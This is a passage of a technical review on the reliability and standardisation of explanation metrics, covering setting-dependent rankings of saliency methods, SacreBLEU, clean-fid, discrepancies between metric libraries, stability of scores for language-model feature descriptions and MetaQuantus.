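On MNIST, LRP moved from last place to first when only the replacement was changed, from uniform noise to blur. Its score went from 25.19 to 19.31, while Saliency's went from 20.23 to 22.96 and KernelSHAP's from 23.94 to 24.87. The next table gives the top-ranked method under the usual setting and under the setting that the second search found for each method.

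| Dataset | Usual setting | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour Saliency | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On PneumoniaMNIST, any of the three methods could win, but some of the wins are narrow, such as KernelSHAP's 19.55 against 19.95 for Saliency, and the paper gives no margin of error. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency won even when the settings were chosen to favour a rival, but its lead could shrink, on ImageNet from about 4 points to less than 1. Manipulation therefore has limits, but a researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one that looks most sensible may carry out the same search without intending to.

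The first search lowered scores more, by 66 to 82 per cent. (The paper's text mentions an improvement of 130 per cent, which is impossible for a positive score that is better when lower.) Part of this fall probably comes from a change of unit. The scores look like areas measured in steps, so removing twice as many pixels per step halves the number of steps and roughly halves the area. This does not improve the explanations, but a reader who compared the score with one from another paper might think it did.

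Even in this study, the printed formula does not match the results. The printed rule for the second search subtracts the sum of the rivals' scores from the favoured method's score. With two rivals and a score that is better when lower, this rule mostly favours settings that raise all three scores. On MNIST, it ranks the usual setting above the one the researchers report for KernelSHAP. All twelve published choices fit a rule that subtracts the rivals' average instead.

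Wickstrøm and colleagues chose faithfulness metrics because they have at least three settings. Localisation metrics often have one or none, so they leave much less room for manipulation.

### Ranking across many settings

Their remedy is the Mean Resilience Rank. They rank the M explanation methods under each setting, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, then divide each rank by M and average the results over all settings. A method can then do well only by outscoring the others under many settings, so one favourable setting no longer helps much.

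With three methods, the possible values are 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and methods that did equally well overall would all get 0.33. Over the four datasets, LRP got 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, with standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.31. This spread is too large to support the conclusion by Wickstrøm and colleagues that LRP and KernelSHAP consistently rank higher than Saliency.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On ImageNet, Saliency had the best score under all four settings in the table above, including the two that the search selected for favouring the other methods. Yet its Mean Resilience Rank on ImageNet is 0.41, the worst of the three. The program may have ranked the methods on each image before averaging, which can reverse an order based on average scores, as in the invented table. Or it may have reversed the ranks by mistake. The paper doesn't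 give enough detail to decide between these explanations, so its ranking is weak evidence about the three methods, although the procedure may be sound.

The remedy requires much more computation. For each explanation method, an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 224 model runs under the usual setting and about 4,700 under all 18 settings. Another choice with two options would double that number. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of results so that researchers don't have to repeat these runs.

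The remedy also depends on a sensible list of settings. The researchers warn that a poor list could make manipulation easier. Someone could add settings that favour one method, and the effect on the outcome could be hard to notice. Their own list has two kinds of noise and one kind of blur, so noise accounts for two thirds of the votes on how to replace pixels.

Averaging ranks over settings also assumes that every setting tests the same quality. In the earlier deletion example with f = a + 2b, a different explanation ranked first under each of the two replacement values, so the two explanations tie on average rank. The tie hides that the correct answer depends on the replacement value. A user who knows which value suits the application learns more from the result for that value alone.

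Finally, a method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method X beats method Y under three of five settings, so X has an average rank of 1.4 and Y has 1.6, where 1 is best. Adding method Z, which comes last under those three settings and between Y and X under the other two, changes X's average rank to 1.8 and leaves Y's at 1.6. Y now ranks first, although no score of X or Y has changed. Adding an explanation method to LATEC can reorder the methods already in the benchmark in the same way, because LATEC also uses average ranks.

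## What standardising a metric settles

Averaging ranks over many settings takes a lot of computation, and the result still depends on the choice of settings. Standardisation addresses the same problem with less computation. Everyone agrees on one implementation of a metric, including all its settings, and publishes scores from it. Researchers in machine translation and image generation have tried this, so there is some evidence about what it achieves.

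### The case for a standard

The main argument for standardising a metric is that it makes scores comparable. If two papers use the same metric, model and data, a gap between their scores has to come from the explanations. This idea motivated both Quantus and OpenXAI. Le and colleagues end their survey by calling for standardised datasets and benchmarks as well as metrics, and ask researchers who invent a metric to consider adding it to an existing toolkit.

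Shared code should also contain fewer mistakes, because more people read and run it than a script written for a single paper.

A standard also makes selective reporting harder. Suppose two explanation methods are equally good, and each of five defensible settings is as likely to favour one as the other. If the settings are independent, a researcher who tries all five has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that favours their own method. With a single agreed setting, the chance is 50 per cent. Real settings are related, so the true difference is smaller, but Wickstrøm and colleagues found a dataset on which any of three methods could come first, depending on the settings.

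Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that, without standard metrics, it will be hard to ensure compliance with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which will require high-risk AI systems to be transparent. Of the three kinds of manipulation they describe, a shared implementation prevents adjusting the evaluation settings, but not optimising explanations for one metric or using adversarial inputs that make an explanation look robust.

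They also want metrics to adapt to each sector, such as healthcare or finance. This conflicts with standardisation, since scores are no longer comparable if hospitals and banks configure the same metric differently. As a compromise, they propose a separate benchmark for each domain, which would at least make scores comparable between two hospitals.

### The case against

A standard setting is only one of the possible settings. The Quantus guidelines recommend changing settings with the task and the data, which is close to the opposite of standardisation. For example, black is a sensible replacement value for part of a handwritten digit because most of the image is already black, but the equivalent in a patient's record would be a heart rate of zero, which is not a sensible replacement.

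Users may also come to treat the standard setting as the definition of the metric. Someone who reads that an explanation has "an infidelity of 2" may not ask which perturbations produced the number, and has less reason to ask as more people use the same default.

Shared code can spread mistakes as well as prevent them. Captum's DeepLIFT left out a normalisation step, and three benchmarks take most of their explanation methods from Captum. If each group had written its own version, their mistakes would have differed, and the disagreement between their results might have exposed them.

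The last objection is that people will tune their methods to a fixed target. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this for text classifiers in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They examine two widely used metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls when the words the explanation selects are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and sufficiency near zero. Hsia and colleagues greatly improved a model's results on both metrics without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs.

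Hsia and colleagues' strategy works because a model can distinguish an extract, the text left after removing it, and a complete text. Suppose a model gives a complete film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. Someone could train it to give 0.9 to short extracts as well, and 0.5 to reviews with an extract removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.4 and sufficiency 0, even if the explanation selects irrelevant words. Hsia and colleagues also inflated scores on EVAL-X, a set of metrics that other researchers designed to prevent such exploits.

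Standardising a metric may replace one kind of manipulation with another. A standard stops researchers from picking the settings that suit their method, but they can still adapt the method or the model to the standard settings.

### Four kinds of agreement

People who ask for a standard may want the same number, the same ranking, the right ranking, or an answer to the right question. The model from the discussion of deletion, f = a + 2b at a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, shows how these goals differ. Two laboratories use deletion to compare an explanation that ranks a first with one that ranks b first, and a lower score is better.

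- **Same number.** Both laboratories replace features with zero and leave out the starting output. Both get 0.50 for the a-first explanation and 0.45 for the b-first one.
- **Same ranking.** One laboratory includes the starting output and gets 1.45 and 1.40. The numbers differ between the laboratories, but both put the b-first explanation ahead.
- **Right ranking.** In this application, a missing feature would really have the value 0.4, which puts the a-first explanation ahead. Both laboratories are wrong, and they agree.
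- **Right question.** The user wants to know which feature to increase to raise the output fastest. The answer is b, because the gradient is (1, 2). Deletion measures the effect of removing features, so even with the right replacement value it favours the a-first explanation.

Researchers who use the same implementation of a metric will get the same scores, and therefore the same ranking of explanation methods, if they also use the same model, data, software version and random draws. Their agreement doesn't mean that the ranking is correct or that the metric addresses the right question, unless the earlier disagreement came from a mistake that the shared code corrects.

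How much a standard settles therefore depends on the kind of choice it fixes. The table lists four choices from the metrics in earlier sections.

| Choice | Is there a best answer? | Effect of fixing it for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of perturbations | Yes, more is better, at the cost of computing time | Makes scores more precise if the standard number is high |
| Whether deletion counts the starting output | No, either will do | Makes numbers match and leaves the ranking alone |
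| Captum's flag for the type of attribution | Yes, but it differs between explanation methods | Gives some methods the wrong calculation |
| Replacement value | It depends on what a missing feature means in the application | Gives everyone the same ranking, which is wrong for some of them |

### BLEU in machine translation

BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human translation of the same text, known as the reference. *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives the formula as

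BLEU = BP · exp( Σ wₙ log pₙ )

Here pₙ is the share of the machine translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, usually for n from 1 to 4. The wₙ are weights, and BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference.

The formula gives comparable scores only if everyone splits text into words the same way. Suppose the machine writes "a rich-text editor" and the reference is "the rich-text editor". Two of the machine's three words match. If the program splits "rich-text" into two words, three out of four match, so p₁ rises from 67 to 75 per cent for the same translation.

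Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's output from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) in twelve translation directions, preparing the texts in three common ways. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between the highest and lowest score was about 1 point on average and 1.8 points from German to English, more than many papers report as an improvement. WMT's way of splitting words gave the highest of the three scores from German to English (33.0 against 31.2 for the lowest) but the lowest from English to Czech (20.1 against 20.7), so a reader can't convert one kind of score into another by adding a constant.

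Ignoring capital letters also raised the German-to-English score from 33.0 to 34.2, and adding a second reference translation raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Post then tried to find out which configuration seven influential papers had used. He couldn't tell for certain for four of them, including the paper that introduced the transformer.

His solution was a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the reference translations itself, so users can't alter them, and it splits both texts into words the same way every time. It also prints a short string of abbreviations that records the settings.

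In Post's example, `tok.13a` means that the program split the text into words by WMT's "13a" rules. The rest of the string gives the program's version and shows that it scored English-to-German translations of the WMT 2014 test set against one reference, distinguished capital from small letters and used exponential smoothing (a rule for phrase lengths with no matches). The test set matters because two versions of the 2014 English–German set are in circulation, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

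Post adopted WMT's rules to keep scores compatible with WMT's results. He doesn't claim that the rules make BLEU a better measure of translation quality, and he explicitly leaves BLEU's weaknesses as a substitute for human judgement to other papers. He followed the example of researchers who evaluate parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. They adopted one program, evalb, with a settings file that specifies choices such as ignoring punctuation. They could have chosen differently, but sharing the same settings let them compare scores across papers for almost thirty years.

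SacreBLEU did not fully standardise how BLEU scores are computed and reported. *TensorBLEU* calls it the gold standard for published scores, but presents a new implementation for computing BLEU on graphics processors while a model is training. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that papers which copied BLEU scores from earlier work did not always use SacreBLEU, even in 2020. Many also left out the settings string, although two SacreBLEU scores are only guaranteed to be comparable if their strings match. SacreBLEU prints the string automatically, but authors still have to paste it into the paper.

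### FID in image generation

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, with lower scores meaning a closer resemblance. A program resizes all the images to 299 by 299 pixels, passes them through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations for the two sets. If each image had a single activation value, FID would be the squared difference between the two sets' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. For example, averages of 5 and 5.5 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

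Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, traced differences in FID to the resizing step. Suppose a program halves the length of a row of pixels that alternates between black and white. If it averages neighbouring pixels, the new row is grey. If it keeps every second pixel, the new row is all black or all white, depending on where it starts. In signal processing, this error is called aliasing. To avoid it, a program has to blur the image before shrinking it, and the more it shrinks the image, the more it has to blur.

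The Python imaging library PIL does this, but the resizing functions used by the common TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID did not, and they also differed from each other. TensorFlow had an option to correct the problem, but the FID calculation left it off by default.

Parmar and colleagues could test which resizing method was better without using FID. They shrank 300 photographs of faces, enlarged them again and compared the results with the originals. The method that adjusts its blur recovered the originals more accurately, and its advantage grew with the amount of shrinking. Their program, clean-fid, therefore standardises the more accurate method, whereas evalb's rule on punctuation mainly needed to be the same for everyone.

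They also found that file compression affects FID. If the real training images are JPEG files, which lose some detail, a researcher can improve a generator's FID by saving its output as JPEG too. The generator is no better, but its images now have the same kind of compression errors as the real ones. A standard has to specify how people store their images as well as how they compute the score.

Correct resizing doesn't show that FID measures what people want from generated images. Parmar and colleagues say they are not trying to establish which metric is best, and they cite criticism that FID is biased and sensitive to the number of images. Scores from clean-fid are not directly comparable with older scores from the other programs, which makes it harder to track progress over time.

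### Libraries that disagree about precision

Implementations can disagree even on precision, a simpler metric than BLEU or FID. Precision is the share of a classifier's predictions of a given class that are correct. *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components* (Salmanpour, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared about 60 metrics across 88 libraries, packages and functions in Python, R and Matlab. For one classifier that predicted the survival of cancer patients, most programs gave a precision of 0.09, but two R packages, caret and yardstick, gave 0.78 for the same predictions.

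Both numbers are correct. The first is the precision for class 1 and the second is the precision for class 0. Salmanpour and colleagues call this a reporting difference, as opposed to an implementation difference, in which programs calculate the same quantity in different ways. Writing "precision for class 1" removes the disagreement without changing any code.

Implementation differences are harder to deal with. For one set of image segmentations, TorchMetrics gave a Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two regions, of 0.99, while the other programs gave 0.007. SymPy returned a p-value of 1.51 for a t-test, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Salmanpour and colleagues did not check which programs were correct, so most of their comparisons don't show which program is wrong. Some of the differences may also come from how they called the functions.

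Several of the same researchers then wrote a library, *AllMetrics*, to resolve these differences (Alizadeh, Oveisi and colleagues, 2025). They tested it on a heart disease classifier for which other programs report a precision of either 0.86 or 0.76. AllMetrics returns both values by default, labelled by class, and users can ask for an average. This is a good solution because it makes users specify which question they are asking.

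Other parts of the library show how hard standardisation is. For the structural similarity of images (SSIM), which compares small windows of two pictures, scikit-image gave 0.11, PyTorch and TensorFlow gave 0.13, and AllMetrics gave a third value, 0.14. Alizadeh and colleagues say that AllMetrics uses the same default window as scikit-image, so window size can't explain the difference between those two.

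Their comparison also seems to misread one of the disagreements. A classifier that sorted iris flowers into three species had precisions of 1.0, 0.40 and 0.55 for the three. TensorFlow reported 0.95, which Alizadeh and colleagues describe as a micro-average, the precision over all predictions pooled together. But when every flower gets exactly one label, the micro-average equals the overall accuracy, which must lie between the lowest and highest recall (the share of each species that the classifier found). Those were 0.44 and 0.90, so 0.95 is too high.

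The figures fit a different explanation, in which TensorFlow treated species 0 as "no" and the other two species as "yes". Suppose the test had 30 flowers, 10 of them from species 0, and the classifier labelled 9 of those 10 "no" and all the other flowers "yes". It would then have labelled 21 flowers "yes", 20 of them correctly, which is a precision of 0.95. It would also have found every "yes" flower, which matches TensorFlow's recall of 1.00. If so, TensorFlow's figures were correct for a grouping that nobody had asked for, and a standard format for reporting averages would not have revealed it.

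### Scoring written explanations of language-model features

Research on language models uses a newer kind of explanation metric that has no standard yet. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are inside the model, unlike the input features discussed in the rest of this reference. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "mentions of legal contracts". A second model scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Researchers use these scores to compare autoencoder designs.

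In a study from July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether these scores are stable enough for such comparisons. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment, and computed four metrics:

- **Simulation** asks the scoring model to predict how strongly the feature responds to each word, and correlates the predictions with the real responses.
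- **Detection** asks it to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.
- **Fuzzing** asks it whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that the feature responds to.
- **Purity** measures whether the feature's strong responses are limited to the concept in the description.

They then changed one part of the process at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), and the wording of the description. For each change they computed the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

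ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The ICC is close to 1 if the same features score well every time, and about 0 if a feature's score on one run doesn't help predict its score on the next. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

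| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

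Rewording the description changed the scores little, except for fuzzing. Drawing different passages from the same texts produced scores almost unrelated to the earlier ones. For every metric except fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in scores and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7 per cent.

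Low values for the text collection are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to computer code may really be clearer in a collection of code than in Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, and this explanation doesn't work there because both are collections of general web text.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers who compare two designs on one text collection and one draw can't reliably attribute the difference to the designs. Their evidence for this is stronger for comparisons between papers than within one. In Pythia, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four text collections, so two papers using different collections could get different means for the same design. Within one paper, both designs can be scored on the same collection, and much of the noise in individual features averages out. The largest gap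 between designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation. With 100 features for each design, that is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. But the gap was only 0.01 for fuzzing, so which design looks better still depends on the metric.

The study also shows a limit of standardisation that BLEU and FID don't. If all laboratories used the same text collection, the same model to write the descriptions and the same fixed draw of passages, they would get nearly the same scores and the same ten best features. But a different draw would have given ten others, so fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable without making it more accurate.

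Averaging several draws makes the scores more reliable. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, the ICC of 0.18 for detection on Pythia would reach 0.75 with about 14 draws. For simulation, where the ICC is about zero, the data don't show that any number of draws would be enough. A useful standard would therefore specify how many draws to average, which requires measuring the noise first.

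### What researchers can do without a standard

The cheapest remedy is to report every setting. For explanation metrics, a toolkit could copy SacreBLEU and print the settings next to each score. An invented string for infidelity might be:

`INFD+pert.black4x4+n.10+seed.0+out.logit+rescale.off+attr.contribution+v.1.0`

A reader could see that another score with `rescale.on` is not comparable. But a string can record only the choices its designers thought of. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a five-item checklist for scores of written explanations: the text collection, how the researchers sampled passages, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist omits the scoring model, although they acknowledge that this choice can influence the results. They used the same scoring model throughout, so their experiments could not show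 how much it matters.

Le and colleagues recommend that toolkit developers compare their metrics with other toolkits and with the original code. This would have exposed the differences between implementations of infidelity before users ran into them. Developers can check against the original code only when it is public, and Quantus's developers say that it usually isn't. These comparisons also show only whether two programs agree, not whether either is correct.

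Tests on tiny models avoid this problem, because a person can work out the right answer by hand. For f = 2a + b at (3, 1), with perturbations that lower one input by 1, the infidelity must be 0 for the gradient (2, 1) and 8 for the contributions (6, 1) if the program does not rescale. A program that returns anything else is not computing the published formula. Other tests check only a property of the score. An explanation compared with itself should get perfect agreement, and the feature agreement in OpenXAI's first edition would probably have failed this test. Checking that every p-value lies between 0 and 1 would have caught SymPy's p-value of 1.51.

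Such tests can't help choose a replacement value, because the code is correct with any of them. A random control can show that a setting is useless for a particular model, but it is a very easy test, since the metric only has to distinguish a real explanation from random numbers.

### Testing the metrics themselves

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a program that scores metrics on two tests. A metric should barely react to a tiny change in the input or the model that leaves the prediction the same, and it should react strongly to a change large enough to alter the prediction. For images, the tiny change adds noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, and the large one adds noise of up to 1.

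For both kinds of change, the program records whether the metric's scores shift and whether its rankings are as expected. The explanation methods should keep their ranks after a tiny change, and the explanations should score worse than before after a large one. The metric's overall score, from 0 to 1, is the average of the four results.

On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation 0.48, and none of the ten metrics came near 1. Even a very good metric would usually reach only about 0.88, because one of the four results that make up the overall score is an average p-value from a test of whether the metric's scores shifted. If those scores change only by random fluctuation, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5.

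More worryingly, after the tiny changes, faithfulness correlation gave the explanation methods the same rank as before in only 33 to 34 per cent of cases. The ImageNet test compared three methods, so ranking them at random would also keep each method's rank a third of the time. For pixel flipping, the figure was 71 to 72 per cent. The test used one implementation of each metric, from Quantus, on one dataset, so the results may reflect the settings more than faithfulness correlation in general. With more random subsets per image, the rankings might well be more stable.

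MetaQuantus can therefore help users choose a metric's settings, since they can compare versions of the metric by how consistently each behaves, without looking at which explanation method scores best. It has settings of its own, such as the strength of the noise and the equal weight of the four results, and other values could rank the metrics differently. Hedström and colleagues also say that it tests only reliability, meaning whether a metric gives consistent results. They argue that nobody can test validity, meaning whether a metric measures the quality in its name, without knowing the correct explanations.
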